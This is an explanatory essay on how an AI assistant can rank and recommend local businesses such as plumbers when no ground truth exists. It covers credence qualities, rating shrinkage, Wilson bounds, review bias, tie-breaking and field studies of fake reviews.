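# How an AI assistant should rank and recommend businesses when it has no ground truth

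## What a business recommendation is and why it has no ground truth

A business recommendation is an AI assistant's answer to someone who wants to know which business or professional to use. In a typical case, a person in a mid-sized city types, "I have a leaking pipe, who should I call?" and the assistant replies with three plumbing firms and a sentence or two about each. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, call such an answer a referral. The word fits because the user gets names to act on, much as they would from a neighbour, rather than the pages to judge that a search engine returns.

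Nobody can look up whether the assistant recommended the right three plumbers, because there is no *ground truth*, meaning an independent record of the right answer. No office keeps a list of which firm in the city does the best work, let alone which would do the best work on the user's pipe. The assistant has to rely on reviews, directory listings, web pages and whatever its underlying model retained from training. Any of these can be biased, out of date, bought or invented.

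### From the request to the answer

The assistant first has to work out what the person wants. The request about the pipe leaves out the district, the budget, whether water is still running, and whether the person rents (in which case the landlord may be the right person to call). The assistant can ask, take the location from the user's device, or guess. If it guesses wrong, even a good list of plumbers is useless, because it could be for the wrong Springfield. The wording of a request can also affect whether the assistant answers. Ibrahim and Zaki tested nine phrasings of the same needs on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The model never refused one phrasing that asked for a list, but for doctors and nursing homes it refused phrasings that asked for personal advice 64–84% of the time.

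The candidate set is the businesses the assistant considers before it chooses which to name. If the assistant looks nothing up, it gives a memory-only answer, and there is no explicit list of candidates. The model produces names that are likely to follow such a question. This can work well enough for a famous hospital. But if the question is about a plumber who has had little written about them, the likely-sounding name may belong to nobody, which is fabrication, or to a real firm in another city. Ibrahim and Zaki found both errors among recommended doctors.

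A search-backed answer starts instead from a web search or a business database such as Google Places, which supplies the listings on Google's maps. This makes fabrication rarer, but a business can enter the candidate set only if the search returns it. Many may be missing, since Murphy (2026) reports in *Local Consumer Review Survey 2026*, written for the marketing firm BrightLocal, that 35% of small and medium-sized businesses have a Google Business Profile and 40% of local businesses have their own website. A good plumber who has neither and relies on word of mouth will probably not be considered.

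Search results may include fake listings, bought reviews and businesses that have closed. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026), an audit of restaurant, café and bar recommendations on Bali, found that assistants named closed venues far more often than they invented venues. In BrightLocal's *Nearly Half of Consumers are Asking AI for Business Recommendations*, co-founder Myles Anderson says that ChatGPT and similar tools cannot access Google's reviews, but Pitenin calls Google Places a principal source for the assistants in the audit. Access probably differs between assistants, and users have no way to tell what theirs can access.

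The assistant picks a few of the candidates. It doesn't have to judge them all by the same standard, so it may choose one firm for its star rating and another because several websites mention it. Visibility, meaning how much people have written about a business online, can replace quality as the criterion without anyone having decided that it should. A payment from a business or a booking site could also influence the choice.

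The assistant then puts its picks in order. Pitenin treats being named and being named first as separate steps, because each was associated with different features of a venue. In the pipe example, an assistant can order three plumbers sensibly and still have left out a better fourth.

Last, it describes them. "Known for fast response and honest pricing" may summarise two hundred reviews or repeat the firm's own advertising, or the model may have written it because plumbers are usually described that way. This last error is hard to catch because the name and phone number are real and only the description is false.

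### Three names and nothing below them

An assistant's answer and a page of search results both rank businesses and leave some out, but Ibrahim and Zaki point out that the assistant shows fewer options. A results page steers attention heavily towards the top but still shows ten entries, while an assistant's answer often contains only three names. Pitenin puts the usual list at three to eight venues out of a market of thousands. A badly ranked plumber on a results page loses some attention, but a user who dislikes the first entry can scroll down and compare. When an assistant leaves out the plumber who came fourth, the user cannot see who it was or why it was left out. The user also may not be able to tell whether the assistant looked anything up, because, as Ibrahim and Zaki observe, an answer from memory often doesn't indicate that the names are unverified.

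Near Media's trade newsletter *Start with Google, Alexa+ Local, SEO v. AEO, Local AI Varies* describes people often getting a shortlist from an assistant, then using Google to check reviews, directions and contact details. These checks can catch a disconnected phone number or a closed business, but they don't help a business that the assistant left off the shortlist.

Estimates of how many people ask assistants for business recommendations depend on the wording of the survey question. The best-known figure comes from Murphy's report, in which 45% of US consumers had used ChatGPT or another generative AI tool for local business recommendations, up from 6% a year earlier. That put these tools third, behind Google (71%) and Facebook. The survey covered 1,002 adults. According to BrightLocal's companion article, the 45% includes anyone who had used the tools this way even once in the past twelve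 months. Use was highest among people aged 30 to 44 (64%) and lowest among those over 60 (24%).

A newer BrightLocal survey of 1,227 US consumers who had searched online for a local business in the previous three months found lower numbers for more frequent use. EMARKETER's *Consumers are starting local searches on Google, then scattering* (2026) reports from it that 23% turned to AI tools during a single local search, and EMARKETER's *Google holds local search dominance as consumers compare sources before buying* puts monthly use at 31%. Yext's *2026 Consumer Search Behaviors Report* (2026) gives a higher figure, with 42.7% of respondents in several countries using AI for local search in the past month. BrightLocal and Yext both sell services to businesses that want customers to find them online, and large figures help to sell those services. The growth is surely real, but the 45% figure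 measures how many people have tried AI for local search and is weak evidence of how many use it regularly.

There is better evidence than surveys on whether the answers change what people do. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) used a panel of people who had agreed to let a company record their browsing, and joined those records to the same people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They looked at cases where an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had not searched for it, visited its site or opened a retailer's page for it in the previous week. They compared the seven days after the answer with three earlier seven-day windows for the same person, starting 14, 21 and 28 days before the answer.

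| What the person did | Earlier windows | Week after a recommendation | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for the brand by name | 2.9% | 7.2% | +4.3 |
| Visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% | +2.4 |
| Opened a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | +1.0 |

Iannelli and Ai also tracked searches for similar brands that the answer had left out, because someone who asks about running watches may have been planning to buy one anyway. If those plans explained the rise, searches for the omitted brands should have risen too. They rose by 0.6 points, compared with 4.4 for the recommended brands in the same answers. Searches for brands that were mentioned but not recommended rose by 1.8 points. A brand's position in the answer made no clear difference, but that comparison pools all mentions, including those of brands people already used, which the rest of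 the analysis excludes.

Both authors work for Scrunch AI, which sells this kind of measurement, and they do not disclose the size of the panel. Nobody assigned the recommendations at random, so a person could already have had a particular brand in mind for reasons that don't appear in the browsing records. The data also included no purchases, and the brands were widely recognised consumer names. Someone who urgently needs a plumber may not know any firm by name, so being on the list could well have a larger effect, but this study cannot show that.

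### What "best" asks

"Who should I call?" and "Who is the best plumber?" contain at least four questions, though they sound like one. The further down the list a question is, the less likely the assistant is to be able to check its answer.

1. Does the business exist, and is it still operating? This has a definite answer. A phone call settles it, and a current map listing usually does, although listings can be fake.
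2. Is it qualified? For regulated trades and professions this is often a matter of public record. Many US states license plumbers. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, publishes a national file of clinicians with their specialties and practice locations, and the Securities and Exchange Commission publishes which of some 17,000 registered investment advisers have disclosed criminal, regulatory or civil events.
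3. Is it good? Here there are only quality proxies, measurable stand-ins such as a star rating, an inspection grade or a disciplinary record.
4. Does it suit this user? Parts of this are checkable, such as opening hours, the area a firm serves or the insurance a doctor accepts. The rest depends on facts and tastes that the user may not have mentioned.

Ibrahim and Zaki are more optimistic about the third question. They write that, for much of the US service economy, official registers show whether a doctor is a good one or whether a firm has a disciplinary record. Registers do show disciplinary records, but the claim that they show whether a doctor is good seems too strong. Medicare's star ratings for hospitals and nursing homes are better proxies than most because they come from a public body with no reason to flatter anyone, but they are still scores built from what somebody chose to measure.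 A clean disciplinary record means only that no one has established misconduct, and plenty of mediocre advisers have one. Ibrahim and Zaki themselves note that there is no national quality register for restaurants.

The fourth question can have different right answers for different users. One of Pitenin's test requests came from an imagined remote worker, new to the Balinese town of Canggu, who wanted a café with good wifi and decent coffee that was quiet enough to work in for a few hours. Another set of requests came from a couple planning a date. A café that suits the remote worker may not suit the couple, so no single ranking of cafés by quality would serve both, even if it were accurate.

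### Why even the customer may not know

Customers might be able to supply the missing ground truth, since they hired the plumber and should know how good the work was. Economists have a standard account of when customers can do this.

In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can learn before paying, from experience qualities, which show only afterwards. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton (2014), in *Credence Services*, illustrate all three with a restaurant meal. The price is a search quality because it is on the menu. The taste is an experience quality because the diner learns it by eating. Whether the kitchen used organic ingredients is a credence quality because the diner cannot tell even after eating. A product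 or service is classified by the kind of quality that matters most to the buyer, so most restaurant meals are experience goods, while repairs and medical care are standard examples of credence goods.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) shows why with the example of a broken-down car. The engine needs only an adjustment, but the mechanic replaces it, and the car runs as it would have after the adjustment. The owner can observe only whether the problem is gone, and can't tell the right repair from an excessive one because the mechanic who did the work also said what work was needed.

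Three kinds of harm can follow: undertreatment (too little work to solve the problem), overtreatment (more work than the problem needed) and overcharging (a bill for more work than the seller did). Which one a dishonest seller will choose depends on what the customer can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer make this argument about a garage, and it also applies to the pipe. Suppose the customer pays only if the pipe stays dry, but cannot see behind the wall. Undertreatment then earns nothing, and the profitable fraud is to make a small repair and bill for a large one. Doing the large repair would cost the plumber more and bring in no extra money. If the customer also asks to see the parts that came out, the plumber can no longer bill for imaginary work, and the risk becomes overtreatment.

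Bad outcomes can mislead as much as good ones. In *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, Emons gives the example of a wisdom tooth that starts to hurt although it was perfectly sound at the last check-up. The patient may wrongly blame the dentist.

Some evidence suggests that sellers exploit the gap. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a US Department of Transportation survey estimate that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. These figures are old and second-hand, and doctors' families may avoid surgery for other reasons. Still, the Swiss result fits the idea that patients who can judge a diagnosis are harder to overtreat.

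This limits what an assistant can learn from even honest reviews. A customer who paid for new pipework when a washer would have done may sincerely give five stars because the leak stopped, and filtering out fake reviews would not remove that one. Lantzy and colleagues compared 158 Yelp reviews from the Washington, DC area and found more unsupported claims in reviews of doctors and mechanics than in reviews of hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners. The sample is small, but their explanation is persuasive. A patient can report that the doctor came three minutes early, but has no comparable evidence on whether the doctor's knowledge was up to date. Reviews of a plumber are therefore decent evidence on punctuality, manners and whether the leak stopped, but much weaker evidence on whether the job was necessary or the bill fair. An assistant that uses them to call someone the "best plumber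 in town" is claiming more than the reviewers were in a position to know.

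## Theory: how much ratings and review counts can show

Even when customers can judge the work, an assistant has to turn their ratings into a ranking. Suppose it is comparing three plumbers. A averages 5.0 stars from 8 reviews, B averages 4.7 from 400, and C averages 4.8 from 40. Sorting by average rating puts A first based on only eight reviews. Sorting by review count puts B first, and would do so even if B averaged 3.9, because review count measures visibility.

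### Moving small samples towards the market average

A shrunken rating uses both numbers. It moves each business's average towards the market average, and the fewer reviews the business has, the further it moves:

shrunken rating = (m × market mean + n × business mean) / (m + n)

Here n is the number of reviews of the business, and m is the weight of the prior, the starting assumption that an unknown plumber is about average. If the market mean is 4.4 and m is 30, every plumber in effect starts with 30 reviews averaging 4.4, which real reviews outweigh as they accumulate. A's adjusted rating is (30 × 4.4 + 8 × 5.0) / 38, or 4.53.

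| Plumber | Reviews | Plain average | Shrunken rating, m = 10 | Shrunken rating, m = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5.0 | 4.67 | 4.53 |
| B | 400 | 4.7 | 4.69 | 4.68 |
| C | 40 | 4.8 | 4.72 | 4.63 |

With m = 30, the order is B, C, A, the reverse of the order by plain average. With m = 10, C comes first. Whoever sets m can therefore decide which business ranks first, so it helps to know how m is chosen.

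A plumber's true average is the rating it would have if every customer left an honest review. Suppose true averages vary around the market mean with standard deviation τ, and single reviews vary around a plumber's true average with standard deviation σ. Before any reviews come in, the best guess for a plumber's true average is the market mean, with variance τ². The average of n reviews has variance σ²/n. If both follow normal distributions, the best combined estimate weights the market mean by 1/τ² and the review average by n/σ², the inverses of their variances. Multiplying both weights by σ² gives σ²/τ² and n, so m = σ²/τ².

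m is large when reviewers disagree a lot about each plumber and the plumbers differ little from one another. If σ is 1 star, m = 30 fits a city where true averages have a standard deviation of about 0.18 stars, and m = 10 fits one where it is about 0.32. The company behind an assistant could estimate both spreads from a city's reviews. *Bayesian Average Ratings* (Miller, 2012) treats the prior more loosely, as a made-up number of starting votes, and lets some items start with more than others (an item with a photo might get three extra). This is risky for local businesses, because extra votes for a good website would reward visibility again.

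Suppose that B and C each bought ten of their five-star reviews. Without those reviews, C falls from 4.63 to 4.57, while B falls only from 4.68 to 4.67. A long record gives some protection against a small fraud, but starting from the figures in the table, C could pass B by buying only twelve more reviews, and A could do it by buying nineteen. An assistant can run this calculation to see how easily its first choice would change.

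### The Wilson lower bound

Another approach ranks businesses by a cautious estimate instead of a best guess. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, recommends the lower end of the Wilson confidence interval, which Edwin B. Wilson worked out in 1927. It works on ratings that are either positive or negative, so someone has to split star ratings first, for example by counting four and five stars as positive. If p is the positive share of n ratings, then

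lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√((p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When every rating is positive this reduces to n/(n + z²). An item with two positive ratings out of two therefore scores 0.34, far below one with 100 out of 101, which scores 0.95. A's eight out of eight scores 0.68.

The two methods disagree most about businesses with few reviews. Suppose a fourth plumber, D, averages 4.1 stars from 400 reviews, 320 of them positive. D is clearly below the market average, and its shrunken rating of 4.12 is well behind A's 4.53. But D's Wilson bound is 0.76, ahead of A's 0.68. The shrunken rating treats a plumber with few reviews as roughly ordinary, while the Wilson bound treats the same plumber as if it were about as bad as those reviews allow, whatever the rest of the market is like. A plumber with no reviews gets the market average as its shrunken rating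 and zero from Miller's code for the Wilson bound.

Miller later called the lower bound a "hack" and proposed stating explicitly how cautious the ranking should be. If ranking a business too high is L times as bad as ranking it too low, its score should be set so that there is a 1/(1 + L) probability that its true share of positive ratings is lower. With Miller's suggested L of 5, that probability is one in six. A then scores 0.82 and D scores 0.78, which puts A ahead again.

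The shrunken rating looks like the better default for local businesses, because the Wilson bound favours firms with long records, even those known to be mediocre. Its extra caution makes more sense when a bad choice would be expensive or dangerous.

### Why more reviews do not cure bias

Both methods treat a large number of reviews as strong evidence. That is right for random error, which averages out, but wrong for bias, which all of a business's reviews may share. Write the business's average as its true average, plus a bias, plus random error. The random error is zero on average and has variance σ²/n, so the expected squared error is

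squared error = bias² + σ²/n

With σ = 1 and n = 400, the random part is 0.0025. A bias of 0.2 stars contributes 0.04, sixteen times as much. Ten times as many reviews would cut the random part to 0.00025 but leave the bias part at 0.04. With that bias, 400 reviews are about as accurate as 24 unbiased ones, although a confidence interval calculated from the 400 would be very narrow.

If every plumber's rating is 0.2 stars too high, the order is still correct. Biases that differ between businesses can distort the order, as when one firm asks only its happy customers for reviews and another asks nobody. An assistant usually can't tell which firms benefit, but it can account for this uncertainty by adding the variance of the unknown bias to σ²/n before it weights the average. If biases have a standard deviation of 0.2 stars, and σ is still 1 and m still 30, the shrunken ratings become 4.50 for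 A, 4.53 for B and 4.54 for C. B no longer leads, and the three plumbers are nearly level.

### Who hires and who writes

*Beyond the Stars* (2026) lists sources of bias other than fraud that researchers have documented, including selection effects, which can make even honest reviews misleading. Li and Hitt (2008), in *Self-Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, modelled one such effect, in which the keenest buyers, such as fans of a book's author, buy first. If they also tend to enjoy the book more, the early ratings overstate what later readers will think of it. If they are unusually demanding, the early ratings understate it. There is no bias if keenness and enjoyment are unrelated or if everyone buys at the start.

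Li and Hitt tested this on 2,203 hardback books on Amazon. The average rating fell over time for 71% of the books and rose for 18%. Across the whole sample, it began about 0.4 stars above its long-run level, and the excess halved roughly every four and a half weeks. For 427 books, the average dropped below its long-run level before recovering. The model predicts such a dip when early praise attracts readers who are then disappointed. Leaving out each book's first five reviews, which friends of the book's writer might have written, made almost no difference.

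A book's text doesn't change after publication, so a fall in quality cannot explain the decline in its ratings. A plumbing firm can get worse, so an assistant that sees the firm's ratings fall has to consider that explanation too.

A large number of reviews does not always show whether a product is good. *Learning from Reviews* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common kinds of customer. Enthusiasts always buy, while sceptics buy only when they are nearly sure that the product is good. In this example, a poor product with a poor reputation sells only to enthusiasts, and roughly 75% of its reviews are positive. A good product with a good reputation also sells to sceptics, who are harder to please, and only about 62.5% of its reviews are positive. A reader who sees only the share of positive reviews cannot reliably tell the two products apart, even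 with 1,000 reviews.

Counting positive reviews as a share of all potential customers, including those who didn't buy, separates the two products (roughly 62.5% versus 37.5%). But an assistant can't calculate this share for a plumber, because it never sees the people who considered that plumber and then called someone else.

Acemoglu and colleagues also show that readers who see the whole sequence of reviews can work out what each customer believed when buying and correct for it. In the model, these readers eventually learn the true quality, provided that some people keep buying, but few real readers could do that reasoning. A more practical result is that, where readers can learn the quality at all, they learn it faster from the number of reviews at each star level than from an average alone. Separate ratings from groups of similar customers help further. So an assistant with access to the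 breakdown of a plumber's ratings should use it as well as the 4.7 average.

*On Information Distortions in Online Ratings* (Besbes and Scarsini, 2018) studies what happens when readers take the average rating at face value. In the model, a customer's satisfaction is the product's quality plus a personal taste for it, and only customers who expect to be satisfied enough buy. The average rating settles at the true quality plus the average taste of those who buy at that rating, so it is too high unless everyone buys.

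Suppose tastes are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and people buy when the rating plus their taste is above 0. A product with true quality 0 ends up with a rating of 0.33, and one with quality 0.5 with a rating of 0.67. The better product still has the higher rating, but the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.33. Besbes and Scarsini prove that ratings never end up in the wrong order in this model, and that a reader who knows how tastes vary can recover the true quality from the average rating.

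That is reassuring for an assistant that only needs to rank businesses, but the proof compares products that have the same mix of customers and the same alternatives. People who need an emergency plumber have little choice, while people who want a bathroom fitter may compare several for weeks, so the two sets of ratings come from differently selected customers. Comparing emergency plumbers' ratings with one another is therefore safer than comparing them with bathroom fitters' ratings.

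Biased ratings can still be very informative. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to predict a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. But sorting sellers into types is easier than ranking three plumbers who all average 4.7 or more. Customers can also judge an eBay purchase more easily than a repair. Ratings are probably much more useful for identifying firms to avoid than for finding the best of several good ones.

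### Adjusting for reviewer, date and platform

A plain average gives every review the same weight and makes no allowance for how generous each reviewer is, but both can be changed. One adjustment compares each rating with the reviewer's other ratings, because four stars from someone who usually gives three is a better sign than five stars from someone who gives everyone five. Dai, Jin, Lee and Luca took this kind of approach to Yelp restaurant reviews, using an adjusted average that accounts for differences between reviewers and for changes in a restaurant over time.

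To account for the age of reviews, Miller suggests a half-life, the time after which a rating counts half as much. With a half-life of one year, a three-year-old review has an eighth of the weight of a new one. If B's 400 reviews arrived evenly over eight years, they would carry the weight of about 72 new ones. Discounting old reviews is sensible if the firm has changed hands or lost its best plumber, but it discards useful information if nothing has changed. A short half-life also makes fraud easier, since older reviews do less to offset a recent batch of bought ones.

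Users rate more generously on some platforms than on others. A plumber rated 4.5 is below average on a site where the typical plumber has 4.6, but well above average on one where the typical plumber has 3.9. An assistant that combines ratings from several sites should therefore compare each rating with that site's mean for the same trade before averaging. It should also check for reviews copied between sites, so that it doesn't count one customer's opinion twice.

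The adjustment for platform needs only market averages, but the other two adjustments need individual reviews with names and dates. An assistant that gets only "4.7 (400)" from a search result can't make those two, so it should treat the 4.7 as a rougher guide.

### When two businesses are nearly tied

B's shrunken rating is 0.05 stars higher than C's. Under the model that produced those ratings, each plumber's true rating has a remaining variance of σ²/(m + n), which with σ = 1 is 1/430 for B and 1/70 for C. The standard error of the gap is then about 0.13 stars, more than twice the gap, and the probability that B is better than C is about 65%. Ratings this close to five stars usually vary less, and with σ = 0.7 the probability is 71%. Both probabilities assume that neither firm's reviews are biased.

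Waiting for more reviews will rarely settle such a case, because few plumbers will ever have enough. The formulas in Miller (2014), *Ranking Items With Star Ratings*, imply that narrowing a 95% interval to half a star takes between 38 and 240 reviews, depending on how much the reviewers disagree. Narrowing it to a tenth of a star takes about 210 reviews even if every reviewer gives five stars, and about 3,000 if ratings are spread evenly over the scale.

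The simplest way to handle a near-tie is to present it as a tie. An assistant can say that B and C look equally good on their reviews, that B has the longer record, and that the user could choose based on who can come today. The assistant needs a rule for what counts as a near-tie, such as a probability below 80% that the higher-ranked business is better. The exact threshold is a judgement, but having one keeps the assistant from calling a business "the best plumber in town" because of a 0.05-star lead.

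A list still has to put one business first. If the assistant always breaks the tie the same way, B is first in every answer because of a difference that may not exist. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum address this problem for rankings in general in *Equity of Attention* (2018). They propose that each ranked subject should receive searchers' attention in proportion to its relevance. A single ranking can rarely achieve that, because two equally relevant subjects cannot both be at the top. They therefore apply the rule to total attention over a series of rankings, so the order can change between them.

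Suppose the first-named plumber gets 60 of every 100 calls and the second gets 40. If B and C are equally good, each should get 50. *Privacy-Preserving Fair Item Ranking* (2023) describes a measure of unfairness that adds up the absolute gaps between attention and relevance. Here the gaps total 20 calls if B is always named first and disappear if B and C alternate. In practice, being on the list may matter more than the order. Iannelli and Ai found no clear effect of a brand's position within an answer, but a plumber who always ranks fourth gets no calls from a list of three. It is therefore most important to vary the order when businesses are nearly tied for the last place on the list.

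Varying the order also produces information. A plumber whom nobody recommends gets fewer customers and so fewer reviews. With few reviews, the plumber's shrunken rating stays close to the market average however good the work is. Occasional recommendations give a good newcomer the chance to build a record.

Sharing attention strictly in proportion to relevance would send some users to plumbers the assistant has reason to think are worse. Varying the order only among near-ties avoids most of that loss in quality. If B and C take turns at the top, the expected quality of the first plumber listed falls by at most about 0.025 stars for the average user.

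An assistant can give each user a single name even when it cannot rank the plumbers against each other. This meets the objection that people want the assistant to choose for them, and that someone with water coming through the ceiling doesn't want a list of equals or a discussion of standard errors. The assistant can pick at random among the tied plumbers, which spreads the calls evenly across them. It is better to break the tie on something that matters to the user, such as who is nearest or who answers the phone at night.

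If the assistant chooses at random, a user who asks twice may get two different names and reasonably wonder whether the assistant knows anything. It would help to keep the choice fixed within a conversation and to describe it as "one of several good options", so the user knows that another plumber would probably do just as well.

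## Field studies of review platforms: bias and fake reviews

An assistant can't determine how biased ratings are from the ratings alone, even if it shrinks them correctly. Field studies estimate the bias using outside evidence, such as laboratory tests of the same products or the posts in which sellers recruit paid reviewers.

### How well ratings track quality

*Navigating by the stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) is the best-known comparison of star ratings with expert tests. It compares average Amazon user ratings with scores from Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests competing products, for 1,272 products in 120 categories, from bike helmets to blood pressure monitors. The two agreed only slightly. According to CU Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016), when two products were compared, the one with the higher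 user rating had a 57% chance of also performing better in the tests, compared with 50% by chance. If both scores followed normal distributions, that would mean a correlation of about 0.22.

User ratings also failed to predict the resale prices of used products, which should be higher for products that last. Expensive products and premium brands got higher ratings than other products with the same test scores. *Should We Reach for the Stars?* (Köcher and Köcher, 2018) repeated the comparison with Consumer Reports and again found a poor correlation.

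Simonson's *Imperfect Progress* (2016), a published reply, objects that few shoppers use Consumer Reports and that user reviews often make quality much easier to estimate. Simonson also questioned whether objective performance is the right standard. De Langhe and colleagues answered that objective performance matters, but they agreed with another critic that they had studied only a small part of what consumers experience.

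This disagreement is partly about what a buyer can observe. Smoke alarm owners learn whether the alarm is easy to fit and whether cooking sets it off, but they usually never learn how it performs in a fire. Fire detection is therefore a credence quality, one that buyers cannot judge even after use, so even thousands of honest owners could not rate it well. Wine is different, because drinkers can taste most of what they are paying for. Kopsacheilis, Analytis and colleagues (2022) analysed about 85,000 amateur ratings of Bordeaux reds from the wine platform Vivino and found that they correlated substantially with professional critics' scores. Some amateurs may have known the price or the critics' verdict before rating, so the two sets of scores are not fully independent.

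By this reasoning, ratings should be a better guide to restaurants than to electricians. This is an inference, since neither study covered local services, but it fits the earlier evidence that reviews of doctors and mechanics contain more unsupported claims.

Ratings also cluster near the top of the scale. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, collected displayed ratings for 203,480 Amazon products. The average was 4.2 stars, and half of the products had between 4.0 and 4.6. These high ratings may be genuine, since most products probably satisfy their buyers. But the narrow range makes it hard to distinguish good products from very good ones, and a distortion of a tenth of a star can move a product past many rivals.

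Review counts contain some information about quality, at least for hotels. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) used TripAdvisor data in which one-star reviews made up 14% of the average hotel's reviews but only 8% of all reviews pooled together, because hotels with more reviews tended to have better ones. The figures don't show how closely review counts track quality, or whether they do so for other businesses, such as plumbers.

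### How early ratings affect later ones

Customers usually see a business's existing rating before they add their own. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether this changes what people write, using 101,281 comments on a news-aggregation site. Over five months, they randomly gave some comments an artificial positive vote, gave others a negative one and left the rest alone. They randomized the votes because a comment with high early ratings might simply be good (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*).

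MIT News reports that a comment with an artificial positive vote was 32% more likely than an untreated one to get a favourable rating from the next viewer, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. An artificial negative vote attracted more negative votes, but other users also corrected it, and the two effects cancelled out. Positive herding appeared in comments on politics, culture and business but not in those on economics, IT or general news.

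Taylor and his co-authors also asked whether the artificial votes had merely attracted different kinds of voters. They found little sign of that. The same kinds of people voted more positively, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions.

If a plumber's first few reviews influence later reviewers in this way, they count twice in the average, once directly and once through that influence. The shrunken rating treats each review as separate evidence, but herding makes 40 reviews worth fewer than 40 independent ones. The effect is probably smaller for plumbers than for comments on a news site, since customers have seen for themselves whether the leak stopped. Dai, Jin and colleagues also allow for herding in the adjusted Yelp average they present in *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*.

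### What an extra star is worth

A business has more reason to cheat if ratings bring in customers. Two studies measured the effect of ratings using Yelp's rounding of average ratings to the nearest half star. A restaurant averaging 3.74 is shown with 3.5 stars and one averaging 3.76 with 4, although their customers were almost equally satisfied. If restaurants just above the threshold do noticeably better than those just below it, the displayed stars are the likely reason.

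Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) combines Yelp ratings with revenue records from the state of Washington. The sample was all Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011). One extra star raised revenue by 5–9%, but only at independent restaurants, presumably because diners already know what a chain serves.

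In *Learning from the Crowd*, Anderson and Magruder (2012) applied the same method to table reservations at 328 restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area. An extra half star caused restaurants to sell out 19 percentage points more often. The chance of selling out at prime dining times rose from 13% at 3 stars to 34% at 3.5 stars.

Both studies assume that nothing except the displayed rating changes at the threshold. The assumption would fail if restaurants averaging 3.74 bought the one review they needed to cross the threshold, because the group just above it would contain more owners who work hard at marketing. An assistant should use the exact average if it can get it, because rounding may make a difference of 0.02 stars look like half a star.

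Anenberg, Kuang and Kung (2022), in *Social learning and local consumption amenities*, used a similar design and found that restaurants were more likely to close after receiving low ratings on Yelp.

Buying reviews is cheap by comparison. On Amazon, the usual arrangement is that the reviewer buys the product, posts five stars and gets a refund. He and colleagues calculated how many extra genuine sales the seller needs to recover the cost of one such review. If λ is the seller's gross margin as a share of the price and Amazon takes 8% commission, then

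break-even sales = (1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08)

To recover the cost of a fake review, the seller of a $25 product needs 2.4 extra sales if the product costs $15 to make and 8.1 if it costs $20. Shoddy products are often cheaper to make, so their sellers tend to recover the cost sooner.

Buying fake reviews makes even more financial sense for a plumber on a site where anyone can post, because the reviewer doesn't have to buy anything, so there is no purchase to refund. Some of the Amazon sellers paid a fee averaging $6.24 on top of the refund, and Mayzlin and colleagues mention advertisements offering hotel reviews for $5. At those prices, one extra repair job would probably pay for dozens of reviews.

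Fake reviews mislead shoppers. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) had 10,000 people in the UK choose among five equally priced products on an imitation of Amazon. One product was worse than the others and one was better. Fake praise for the worst product led more people to choose it, and the estimated loss to consumers was about 12 cents per dollar spent.

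### Measuring fraud without labelled fakes

Researchers can rarely label individual reviews as real or fake, because a good fake looks like a real review. They can still estimate which businesses cheat and how much, but each method depends on an assumption that they cannot fully test with the data.

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used Yelp's filter, which sets aside reviews it classifies as suspicious, to study review fraud. It had filtered about 16% of the restaurant reviews in their data. Filtered reviews were more common for independent restaurants and for those with weak reputations or close competitors. Treating this as a pattern of fraud assumes the filter's mistakes are spread evenly across restaurants. If the filter distrusts new accounts, and small independents get more of their reviews from first-time reviewers, independents would seem to cheat more even if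 all of them were honest. To guard against this, Luca and Zervas also examined businesses that Yelp had caught trying to buy reviews in a sting operation, and those data supported the main results.

Mayzlin and colleagues compared two travel sites with different barriers to posting instead of judging individual reviews. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked the hotel through the site within the previous six months. In October 2011, they collected reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized and large US cities, then checked whether the gap between the two sites' reviews was larger for hotels with more reason to cheat.

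An independent hotel with a small owner has the most reason to fake reviews. If a company that owns 41 hotels fakes a review for one of them, only that hotel benefits, but all 41 may suffer if the company gets caught. This happened to an Irish hotel group after an executive at one of its hotels solicited positive reviews. TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews from others in the group.

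The estimates fit this account. An independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to one of these independents had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 120 reviews and 3.52 stars. Removing seven five-star reviews would lower that average to 3.43, and removing six one-star reviews would raise it to 3.65. A hotel that praises itself and attacks its neighbour could gain about 0.2 stars relative to that neighbour. In the earlier plumber example, a bias of that size made 400 reviews about as accurate as 24.

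The method assumes that users of the two sites place the same value on a hotel's ownership and chain membership, and on those of its neighbours. This is easy to accept for ownership, which guests rarely know, but less safe for chain membership. If TripAdvisor's users like independent hotels more than Expedia's do, the same gap could appear without any fraud. The estimates are also differences between groups of hotels, so they don't show the total number of fake reviews.

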